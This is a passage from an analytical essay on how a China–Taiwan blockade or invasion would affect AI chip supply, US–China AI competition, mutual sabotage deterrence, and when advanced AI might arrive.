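|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 year | At once |
| 16 times | 2 years | 3.4 years |
| 64 times | 3 years | 6.8 years |

With these numbers, the war brings advanced AI forward only if advanced AI would otherwise have been less than about 17 months away. A smaller drop in chip supply or a larger jump would raise that threshold. Any better methods that came from extra risk-taking would also raise it, because they need no new chips.

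### A short war may end too soon

One trader on the Manifold market on this subject argued that a war between China and Taiwan would probably be too short for military research to outweigh the disruption to the chip supply. Governments are also slow to start. American officials set up a uranium committee in 1939 but did not begin a full-scale atomic bomb programme until December 1941. A four-month blockade could end before Congress agreed on what to fund.

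However, fear can last longer than the fighting. If China took Taiwan in a month, the United States would have lost its main source of chips to a rival and might go on spending for a decade. Preparations can also begin before a war. The same trader noted that the expectation of an invasion was already encouraging work on drones.

The conflict most likely to bring advanced AI forward may therefore be one that frightens governments but leaves the chip factories running. A quarantine that let fuel through, or a blockade that China lifted after two weeks, could start a crash programme while developers still received nearly all of their chips. The objection about missing chips would then mostly disappear. But such a crisis might be too mild to persuade Congress to spend trillions or companies to merge.

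### Rivals may sabotage each other

A crash programme might make China more willing to attack American AI projects, and the United States might attack China's too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that a country has reason to disable a rival's project if the rival is seeking sole control of AI far beyond human ability. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may then be able to dominate every other country. The threatened country could respond with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because each side knows the other has reason to do this, neither dares to make an open attempt at dominance. The paper argues that this already describes the relationship between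 the leading AI powers.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a rival threatens to act earlier, before an AI project succeeds. If the threat works, countries hold back and AI develops more slowly than in an open race. If it fails and rivals carry it out, they destroy chips and interrupt research. Either outcome would delay advanced AI, and during a chip shortage nobody could quickly replace the damaged hardware.

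*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Philip Root (2026), reaches a similar result with game theory. It begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Each pair gives the outcome's value to the United States and then to China, counting security as well as growth.

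| | China leaves US projects alone | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US leaves Chinese projects alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Root's model, if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. Sabotage is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both countries end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by holding back. Root adds the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to others.

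The model predicts mutual sabotage because it assumes that the United States and China are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can't show that they really are. In peacetime, each country is restrained by how much it could lose from retaliation. A war over Taiwan would weaken that restraint, because the two countries might already be attacking each other's ships and bases. Even then, leaders might avoid striking a data centre because it would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power.

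The RAND collection also gives reasons to doubt that the threat would work as neatly as nuclear deterrence. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when countries can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a country might attack a project that was years from success, or ignore one that was nearly finished. James Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring invasion even after AGI arrives. Leaders who agreed with him would fear losing the race less, so they would have less reason to rush or to sabotage their rivals.

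Supporters of a crash programme can reply that a government would defend it. Mueller lists three ways to prevent an attack: make it likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something for holding back. Threatening retaliation is hard when nobody can prove who caused a failure, so the defender has to rely mostly on secrecy and protected sites. Aschenbrenner regards protection from sabotage as one of the main reasons for a government project. But pooling the work would put the best researchers, and perhaps the largest data centre, in one place, which would make it easier to disrupt.

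Sabotage could also hurt one country more than the other. If one lost half its compute and the other lost a tenth, advanced AI might arrive later in both, but the less damaged country would gain a lead.

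## The case that a conflict would change who leads more than when AI arrives

A conflict over Taiwan would slow AI developers in both the United States and China, but probably not by the same amount. The country that was slowed less could take the lead, despite progressing more slowly than before. Advanced AI arrives when the first country builds it, so its arrival might be delayed by much less than the harder-hit country was.

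Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would build advanced AI in 2030 and China in 2031. A war then delays American developers by three years and Chinese developers by six months. China now gets there first, in the middle of 2031. The United States has lost three years, but the world as a whole has waited only about 18 months longer. As a formula:

date of first advanced AI = the earlier of (US date + US delay) and (Chinese date + Chinese delay)

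Chinese models are currently only slightly behind American ones, which limits how long a war could delay the first advanced AI if China escapes most of the damage. Sherry Hsiao reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) that the American lead is generally believed to be a matter of months, though its true size is hard to assess.

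However, Chinese developers might not keep up their pace without American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes the small gap between them partly to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these Chinese companies and has an interest in describing them as dependent. But if the paper is even partly right, a delay in the United States would also delay China, and China would be less likely to take the lead than in the example.

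### Who would lose more

Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and its allies would lose far more than China from a conflict over Taiwan. The West has many more AI chips than China, but it depends on Taiwan for new ones. China has been building its own chip industry, and each year spends the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories. An invasion could therefore reverse the West's advantage in chips and, they warn, leave China as the single dominant power.

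They also expect a country's strength to depend on both how good its best AI system is and how many systems it can run. A country with excellent models and few chips could lose economically to one with slightly worse models and many chips. In a chip shortage, the United States could therefore lose its lead in using AI while it still led in developing it.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is less sure that China would come out ahead, because China also gets much of its compute from chips made in Taiwan, some bought legally and some smuggled. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop the legal sales and crack down on the smuggling. American developers would start with a larger stock of chips and would still have TSMC's Arizona factory and whatever Intel could make. The post is "pretty uncertain" about the balance and suggests that it depends on whether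 American or Chinese factories expand faster.

Both arguments can be right, because the first is mainly about the supply of new chips and the second gives more weight to the chips already in use. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little over three years. A one-year interruption would shrink the American lead in compute without ending it, but an interruption of four or five years would probably end it if Chinese factories kept expanding.

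The fighting could also damage chip production in China. According to the post, Chinese factories would probably suffer less than Taiwan's unless the United States bombed them, which it might do if TSMC's factories were already gone. China could also disable American factories with cyberattacks, and the United States would probably respond in kind. If neither country could then make chips, the larger American stock of chips would matter even more.

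Since China would struggle to run captured factories without TSMC's engineers, it might gain much more from a negotiated settlement. In the post's scenario, China blockades Taiwan or takes some outlying islands, then demands concessions. To end the crisis, the United States might loosen its export controls or let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. American leaders who didn't expect advanced AI soon might see this as a minor concession, or even as a way to open a new market for American companies. A short blockade that destroyed nothing could then help China more than an invasion that ruined the factories, and it would barely delay AI.

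### A simulation of an invasion in 2026

A simulation posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025 estimated how quickly an invasion could change who leads in AI. Its starting figures come from *AI 2027*. In the simulation, the leading American developer has about nine times the compute of the leading Chinese one in May 2025. The American developer's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and the Chinese developer's grows fivefold, so without a war they would have equal compute in January 2031.

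In the simulation, an invasion cuts the American developer's supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. The US government responds by giving the developer its American rivals' chips, which immediately makes its compute 2.5 times larger. China does the same for its own leading developer in May 2026. In January 2027, China steals an advanced American model and catches up on all the research done until then.

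The author tried two assumptions about how much compute matters. In the first, the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, so a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The United States stays ahead, but with the theft its lead shrinks to three months after an invasion in March 2026, or eight months after one in November 2026. In the second, speed is proportional to compute, and China catches up by mid-2028 after the March invasion and by late 2028 after the November one. Under both assumptions, the later invasion hurts the United States less because American developers have eight more months to accumulate chips.

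The simulation's answer to who would lose more is largely an assumption. The author writes that an invasion would force both countries to rely on chips made at home, but the code cuts only the American supply and lets the Chinese developer's compute keep growing fivefold a year. Changing that assumption makes a large difference. The figures below use the simulation's numbers for a November 2026 invasion and an 18-fold cut in the American supply.

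| What the invasion does to China's supply of new chips | Time until the Chinese developer has more compute |
|---|---|
| No effect, as in the simulation | 13 months |
| Cuts it by half | 19 months |
| Cuts it 18-fold, like the American supply | 51 months |

In the simulation, the American lead in compute lasts more than four years if the invasion hits both countries equally hard, and about a year if China is untouched. The true figure would depend on how much of China's growth in compute comes from its own factories, which the simulation may overestimate. An analysis cited by Anthropic forecasts that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027.

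The dates in the simulation have passed. China did not invade in March or November 2026, and it did not merge its AI companies. On the simulation's growth rates, the American advantage in compute should have fallen from about nine to one in May 2025 to about five to one by October 2026, even before any merger. Parrack's estimate that month was still nine to one, although he compares whole countries and the simulation compares single companies. The simulation is useful for illustrating how a large stock can protect a country for a while after its supply collapses, but not for forecasting how long that protection would last.

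### AI as a reason to attack

If AI could determine which country dominates, a country that is falling behind has a reason to start a war over it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China expects the United States to reach superintelligence three months before it does. China would then have "a strong incentive to flip the gameboard", perhaps by striking American data centres. The same fear might persuade both countries to make a deal.

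Governments have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened. Fear of a rival's new weapon can lead a government to consider an attack without making one likely.

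In *TSMC Risk*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argues that an attack on Taiwan's factories would slow American AI without hitting American soil. He notes that nuclear weapons had no comparable weak point, but advanced AI depends on factories that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argues, China's best strategy would be to eliminate TSMC.

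Taiwan's "silicon shield" is supposed to protect it because China needs its chips too. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened this protection, because each control on Taiwanese chips leaves China with less to lose from a war. Meanwhile, the American lead in AI has come to depend on those chips, so China has more to gain by cutting off the supply. An attack could achieve unification and level the competition in AI at the same time.

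Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think China's opportunity may be shrinking. An attack would do the most damage to American AI while the United States still depends on Taiwan. Until packaging and research are fully established in Arizona, even the chips TSMC makes there have to go to Taiwan before customers can use them. They doubt that the United States will achieve any meaningful independence before 2030. TSMC has since added $100 billion to its planned American investment, for a total of $265 billion, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). The new factories would make the United States safer once they were running, but the prospect of them gives China a reason to act sooner.

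That reason matters only if China's leaders expect AI to be decisive soon, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick admit that outsiders can't tell whether Xi does. China may think American talk of AGI is overblown, and it seems more interested in applying AI in areas such as robotics. It is also trying routes to advanced AI other than large language models. China's weak economy and doubts about its military are further reasons to wait. The two researchers expect politics to remain the main influence on China's decision, with AI as an additional incentive.

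Thompson proposes keeping China dependent on Taiwan, so that it would lose its own chip supply if it attacked. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and have TSMC make chips they design, but would ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories. China would have more compute in the meantime, and Thompson accepts a smaller American lead in exchange for a lower risk of war. Amodei, whom Thompson quotes, wants to protect the American lead and compares selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

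### Seizing the factories or destroying them

Hsiao doubts that AI is driving China's policy on Taiwan, since China wanted the island long before large language models existed. She also points out that China seems to expect to build its AI industry without Taiwan. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. If Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip factories, cutting Chinese companies off from them would make little sense.

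This is good evidence against the idea that China would invade to seize the factories, but weaker evidence against the idea that it would attack to deny them to the United States. If China no longer used TSMC, it would lose little by destroying the factories. The proposed rule would therefore weaken the silicon shield further and defeat Thompson's plan, which depends on Chinese companies continuing to buy.

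The same distinction limits a more hopeful argument, that supply chains deter war. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) found that the amount countries trade matters less for preventing military conflict than what they trade. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy exports, and then found other buyers. Trade deters war better when it involves something that only one supplier can provide, such as ASML's machines, which the paper gives as an example. TSMC's most advanced factories can't operate without them.

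They argue that Taiwan would be in more danger if TSMC did not depend on foreign suppliers, because China could then capture the factories, run them and take the lead in the industry. But TSMC relies on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, so captured factories would soon stop working. That should discourage an invasion aimed at gaining chips, but not a missile strike aimed at depriving the United States of them.

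Pham and Scholten also discuss a rival theory by the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. Leaders who depend heavily on trade and expect to lose it may decide to fight. Chinese leaders have watched the United States restrict their access to AI chips, so under Copeland's theory they have less reason for restraint. The theory also suggests that Thompson's plan would work only if China believed a later American government would keep selling.

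Taiwan's chips may also protect it by giving the United States a reason to defend the island. In November 2026, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, appealed to this interest by calling Taiwan an "indispensable" partner for American AI ambitions, Voice of America reported. In *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), Lyle Goldstein objects that such appeals could draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power, and that protecting chip factories does not justify one.

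Whether the United States fights would affect who ends up ahead in AI. If it stays out, China's own chip factories probably survive. If it joins, those factories and American data centres both become possible targets. American intervention could therefore prevent China from taking the lead, but also delay advanced AI for longer in both countries.

### How a change of leader could move the date

The size of the lead affects how fast developers choose to go. Competition already leads companies to cut corners, as Brundage argued, and Anthropic adds that a close race makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that China would then be easier to engage on safety. Parrack argues that the United States can already slow down without losing its lead, because more compute lets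 it run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

A war could remove that room. If the American advantage in compute fell from 9:1 to 2:1, a pause would look much riskier, and both countries might use their remaining chips with less caution. But a war could also widen the gap, at least for a few years, if China lost its imported and smuggled chips while American developers kept their larger stock. American developers might then feel able to slow down, which would delay advanced AI for a reason largely unrelated to the shortage.

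Even with the lead over China that Anthropic hopes for, American developers could spend at most one or two years on extra caution and still finish first. Losing that lead would therefore bring advanced AI forward by at most one or two years, and it would not change the date if the developers would not have slowed down anyway. Amodei blames commercial incentives for making the race more dangerous, and American companies would still be competing with each other however far behind China was.

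An American lead wide enough to make Americans feel safe slowing down could also persuade China to attack Taiwan. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he also asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. The Chinese government dismissed his plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

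The effects of China taking the lead are harder to predict. The United States would have strong reasons to start the crash programme that some Americans already want, but it would have fewer new chips to run it on. Chinese developers might move quickly and take few precautions. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, though these laboratories were behind American companies then and might behave differently if they led. If Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right that China cares more about applying AI than about reaching AGI, a Chinese lead could spread existing AI widely but delay advanced AI.

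## How much chip production would stop, and how long replacing it would take

The effect of a conflict on the pace of AI development, and on who leads it, depends partly on how many chips developers would lose and for how long. A quarantine that let fuel through might reduce the world's chip supply very little. An invasion would probably stop more than 90% of AI chip production immediately, and much of that production could still be unreplaced three years later.

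The table gives rough estimates of how many finished AI chips would reach buyers, as a percentage of the number just before the conflict. The estimates assume that the conflict starts in 2027 or 2028 and doesn't spread to South Korea. They are based on the evidence below about electricity, factories outside Taiwan and rebuilding. The last column is much less certain than the first.

| Conflict | First month | First year as a whole | Year three |
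|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine that lets fuel through | 90–100% | 80–100% | 100% or more |
| One-month blockade | Under 10% | 80–95% | 100% or more |
| Six-month blockade | Under 10% | 20–40% | 80% or more |
| Invasion | Under 10% | 5–15% | 20–50% |

Without a conflict, chip production would have kept growing. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that the company would significantly increase capacity in 2028 and 2029, according to Stratechery. A developer that received as many chips in year three as it did before the conflict could therefore still have far fewer than it had planned for.

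### How long the electricity would last

In a quarantine, finished chips could still leave by air, but fuel and many factory chemicals arrive by sea. Taiwan's storage tanks hold less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates more than 40% of the island's electricity. Slow inspections of gas tankers could therefore cause power cuts even if China eventually let every ship through. Insurers could also cause power cuts by refusing to cover the voyages. Because of these risks, the estimate for a quarantine's first year goes as low as 80%.

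A blockade that closed the airfields would immediately stop finished chips from leaving Taiwan. The shortage would reach data centres somewhat later, because servers being assembled in other countries already contain chips that left Taiwan weeks earlier. The factories could keep running until the power failed.

CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade of Taiwan and published the results in *Lights Out?* (2025). Energy was Taiwan's weak point in the games. At the launch event, recorded in CSIS's *Report Launch*, the researchers said that if no ships got through, coal would run out in the ninth week and electricity production would fall to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. By week 26 oil would also have run out, leaving electricity production at 16%. Defense News (2025) reported that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop once electricity fell to 20%.

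Chip production might stop well before the ninth week, though. Once the gas ran out, the government would have to ration electricity and would have little reason to use it to make chips that couldn't leave the island. It might give the factories only enough power to protect their machines.

In CSIS's comparison, a Taiwan that had prepared its energy supply still had 80% of its electricity in the eighth week of a total blockade, while one that had moved further away from coal and nuclear power and relied heavily on gas had 20%. Taiwan has been closer to the second scenario, and closed its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025.

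These figures describe the worst case, because some ships would probably get through. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that CSIS called a blockade a severe but "not insurmountable" challenge. The most important preparation was being able to hire or requisition a huge merchant fleet. Taiwan would also need enough gas carriers, and governments would have to insure the ships when commercial insurers pulled out.

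An airlift could not replace the ships. FlightGlobal notes that Taiwan has about eight times as many people as West Berlin had during the airlift of 1948–49. Routes from friendly bases would be up to six times as long as Berlin's, and planes can't carry liquefied gas. But planes that brought in food or medicine could take chips out, since a year's output of AI chips weighs little compared with other cargo. An airlift might therefore save finished chips without helping TSMC make more.

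A long, contained blockade may also be unlikely. In five of the CSIS games, players could change strategy during play. Most were reluctant to escalate, but they kept making small escalations as signals, and the other side responded to each one. Naval forces fired on each other in all five games. A blockade that starts as the scenario in the table's third row could therefore become the one in the fourth.

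### Restarting an undamaged factory

TSMC can restart quickly after an earthquake if everything around its factories still works. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, the company had more than 70% of its machines running again within 10 hours. It estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion, or roughly $90 million. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 struck closer to its factories in Tainan and cost it about NT$5.3 billion. Both losses were tiny for TSMC, and neither earthquake caused a lasting shortage.

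In those cases, however, the power came back quickly, the staff went to work and suppliers could send spare parts. After a six-month blockade, engineers would have to check thousands of idle machines. New wafers would then take about three months to pass through the factory, before packaging and testing. Buyers could therefore lose well over half a year's chips. In the year after the blockade began, they might receive almost nothing for nine or ten months, then two or three months of normal deliveries, along with any chips that TSMC had finished before the power failed.

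The 2026 war in the Gulf disrupted exports of natural gas and helium, which tested how chip production copes with losing energy and materials. Taiwan buys much of its natural gas from the Gulf, and Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. TSMC still reported another record quarterly profit in July and raised its spending forecast for the year to as much as $64 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026).

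That month Taiwan's economy ministry also dismissed a warning by Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, that a disruption to the island's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that the ministry called the supply chain resilient. The events of 2026 support that view for cases where only one region stops exporting, because Taiwan could buy from others. A blockade would cut Taiwan off from all its seaborne suppliers at once.

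A smaller accident at a supplier can also disrupt chip production. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes an outage at a Linde plant that supplies gases to TSMC's factory in Arizona. Impure gas got into the factory, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. The factory's profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million that quarter, although TSMC has not said how much of the drop the accident caused.

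### What factories outside Taiwan could make

Over 90% of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, according to Patel and colleagues. Its factories in Arizona would help replace some of that, but those in Japan and Germany wouldn't help much, because they make or will make older kinds of chips for cars and cameras.

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm). Newer processes have smaller numbers, but these no longer match the size of anything on the chip. The dates in the table come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

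| Arizona factory | Progress in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | In production since late 2024; output still rising in July |
| Second (3 nm) | Machines due from the fourth quarter of 2026; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Machines due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation had begun by July |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December; no public production date |

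According to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026), the whole plan covers between six and more than ten factories, along with packaging plants and a research centre. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Wei announced another $100 billion at the December ceremony, though the $265 billion may already include it. Either way, the money would make little difference to a conflict before 2030, since a factory that TSMC starts planning now would barely be running by then.

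The first factory's volume is larger than its share of TSMC's capacity might suggest. It supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). Patel and colleagues put the size of such chips at around 100 square millimetres, compared with nearly 800 for one of Nvidia's largest processors. By area alone, the silicon that goes into Apple's chips could make about 12 million Nvidia processors:

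100 million × 100 mm² ÷ 800 mm² = 12.5 million

The true number would be lower, perhaps half of that, because large chips waste more space at the edge of a round wafer and are more likely to contain a flaw. Even so, a government that reassigned Apple's production capacity to AI companies could obtain several million processors a year without building a new factory. This is the main reason to expect AI chips to recover faster than advanced chips in general. The processors would still need memory and packaging, and designs for the 3 nm process would have to wait for the second factory.

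Samsung and Intel are the other two companies that could make AI processors in large numbers. Samsung is investing about $45 billion in two factories in Taylor, Texas, and has Tesla as its first major customer there, TechSpot reports. Intel is expanding in Arizona and has announced a campus in Ohio that could cost $100 billion. The US government is taking a 10% stake in Intel, and Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion, partly to preserve an American alternative to TSMC. Projects under way should raise US chip capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still make only about 10% of the world's chips of all kinds.

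Nvidia would first have to rework its designs for Samsung's or Intel's processes, and Ben Thompson of Stratechery also expects that to take years. He thinks Intel's technology is close to TSMC's, but customers have avoided the risk of switching. If AI companies reworked more of their designs in peacetime, a war would delay them less, because those designs could already be made on a second process.

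Forecasts of American chip production can be badly wrong. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimated that $23 billion in subsidies should be enough for U.S. factories to meet all domestic demand for advanced logic chips until about 2027. But at the end of 2026, TSMC had one Arizona factory in production, and demand for AI chips far exceeded supply. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks American production is unlikely to keep up with rising demand, or to replace Taiwan's in the foreseeable future.

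### Packaging and memory

The first wafer of AI chips that TSMC made for Nvidia in Phoenix still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC had built its advanced packaging plants near its main chip factories and had none in Arizona. Few other companies could take on the work.

This probably still applied to most Arizona AI chips in December 2026. Chen described packaging in Arizona as picking up along with the factories in July, but the plans EconoTimes reported in December still listed packaging plants as something TSMC intended to build. In a war during 2027, Arizona might therefore produce millions of processors that nobody could turn into working AI chips. Packaging plants are simpler than chip factories and faster to build, so a determined effort should ease this bottleneck within a year or two. The bottleneck is the main reason the estimate for an invasion's first year stays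 below 15%.

A wider war could also cut off high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Tom's Hardware reports an analyst's view that an invasion of Taiwan would also stop South Korean chipmakers. Taiwan has 22% of the world's chip capacity and South Korea 28%, so a war that stopped production in both would halve the world's capacity. South Korea imports nearly all its fuel, and the American bases there give China a reason to attack it if the United States joins the fighting. But China might prefer to keep South Korea neutral, so losing both countries' production is far from certain.

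If South Korean memory production did stop, Micron would be the only large supplier left. It has about a fifth of the market, and some of its factories are in Taiwan. Samsung's main processor factories are also in South Korea, which would leave only its Texas site as an alternative to TSMC. AI chip output might then be a few per cent of normal in the first year and perhaps 10–20% in the third.

### Under 15%, 40% or 50%

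Lien Hsien-ming, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taiwan, forecast in January 2026 that TSMC would make less than 15% of its most advanced chips in the United States by 2029, mainly because its third Arizona factory would struggle to reach mass production by then (IntelliNews, *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected*, 2026).

The US government wants much more. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, aimed to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States in the same period. TechSpot reports that he also told technology companies to buy 50% of their chips from American factories or face 100% tariffs on the rest.

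The three numbers measure different things. Lien's 15% is a share of TSMC's advanced production, and Lutnick's 40% is a share of Taiwan's whole chip industry. The 50% is a share of what companies buy, so chips from Intel, Samsung or Micron could count toward it. The gap is still very large. American companies design most of the advanced chips that TSMC makes, so they could hardly buy half of those chips domestically if TSMC made less than 15% of them in the United States.

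Lien may have been a little too pessimistic about the third factory. The second should begin volume production within about a year of its first machines arriving. If the third takes as long, it would start in the second half of 2028. But a factory takes time to reach full output, and TSMC is also adding capacity in Taiwan, which lowers Arizona's share. It plans another 3 nm factory in Tainan, due to start production in the first half of 2028, and is converting some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Taiwan's government has also pressed TSMC to keep most of its newest processes on the island, according to CSIS's *Silicon Island*.

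About 15% is therefore a sensible assumption for a conflict in 2029. A government that gave AI chips priority could still get more than 15% of their previous supply from the remaining capacity, because phones and computers normally use much of the world's advanced capacity.

### Why recovery estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure the recovery of different things.

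| Estimate | Source | What has to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | A report cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Other companies' technology, to TSMC's level |
| 2–3 years | Wei, quoted by Stratechery | One new factory in peacetime |
| At least 10 years | Breckenfeld, on *ChinaTalk* | Advanced production without TSMC's engineers |
| About 15 years | Schneider, on *ChinaTalk* | World chip production |
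| "Decades" | Patel and colleagues | Advanced logic chips, starting from zero |

The post doesn't give the assumptions behind the 20-month figure, but from its description, the figure seems to be an estimate of TSMC's technological lead. TSMC introduces a new process generation every two or three years, so 20 months would be less than one generation. Samsung or Intel could match TSMC's best chip in that time and still produce only a small fraction of TSMC's volume. They could match it without TSMC's engineers, but only if their own factories, suppliers and tool makers kept working normally.

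Wei's figure of two to three years is a better guide to volume. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* gives three to five years and more than $20 billion for an advanced factory, assuming that skilled workers, materials and machines are available. TSMC can build faster in Taiwan, where its new Tainan factory is due to start 15 to 20 months after the October 2026 report of the plan. Patel and colleagues found that permits alone take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. A wartime government could speed up permits, but every chip company would be trying to hire the same builders.

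The peacetime shortage of AI chips is a useful check on these numbers. Demand took off after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and in January 2026 Wei was still hoping that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 or 2029. Part of that delay came from TSMC's decision to cut investment in 2023 and 2024 for fear of building too much. After an invasion, the demand would be clear, but companies might still hesitate to build if they thought a peace deal could bring Taiwan's factories back into production.

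ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* sets out Schneider's forecast of 15 years, which combines several losses. He expects the replacement to cost trillions of dollars and the world to lack factories, tools and know-how all at once. Losing Taiwan's 22% of world capacity would not by itself push production back to early-2000s levels, so the forecast depends heavily on what factories in other countries buy from Taiwan.

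Chipmakers outside Taiwan buy a lot from Taiwanese suppliers. Companies such as Unimicron and Nan Ya make the small circuit boards that chips sit on, and ASE is one of the largest packaging and testing companies. Taiwan is also an important producer of wafer materials, according to CSIS. Most of TSMC's raw material suppliers have not set up in Arizona, so its factory there depends on shipments from Asia. A shortage of circuit boards or chemicals could idle an American factory for months. It seems unlikely to last 15 years, because these products are easier to make than chips and Japanese companies already make many of them.

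Tool makers are a second point of disagreement. ASML and the other leading tool makers are based outside Taiwan, so they could still supply new factories if a war were confined to the island, but not all at once. In a Bristol AI Safety Centre report on Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason cite a 2022 estimate that TSMC owned half of all ASML's machines. ASML delivers only a few dozen extreme-ultraviolet machines a year. If a war destroyed those in Taiwan, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for several years.

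The longest estimates assume that TSMC's engineers are also unavailable. The company has more than 83,000 employees, and 87% of them work in Taiwan, which leaves about 11,000 in all other countries, including China. TSMC began its first American factory in Washington state in 1996. It took four years to get operations there running normally, even in peacetime and with help from headquarters.

Production in Arizona has gone better. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's Arizona business said that its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues caution that TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan, and that the first Arizona chips were small and so easier to make. The result shows that Americans and visiting Taiwanese engineers can copy a mature process, but not that they could develop the next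 one without the research centre in Hsinchu.

If the chip factories in Arizona and South Korea and the tool makers escaped the war, AI chip output could plausibly return to its old level in about four to seven years, with three to five years to build new factories and one or two more to raise their yields. Recovery would take decades only if the world had to start from nothing, which it would not by late 2026. A recovery of 15 years would require the loss of most of the engineers and long shortages of several other inputs.

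### What happens to TSMC's factories and staff

Recovery would be much faster if the factories survived and Taiwan kept control of them. Under Chinese control, even intact factories would add little to the world's supply as long as foreign suppliers stayed away. Yadav and Reason doubt that countries would keep up broad sanctions on China for long, since several American partners never joined those on Russia. But the ban on selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines has lasted for years, and it needs only a few governments to cooperate.

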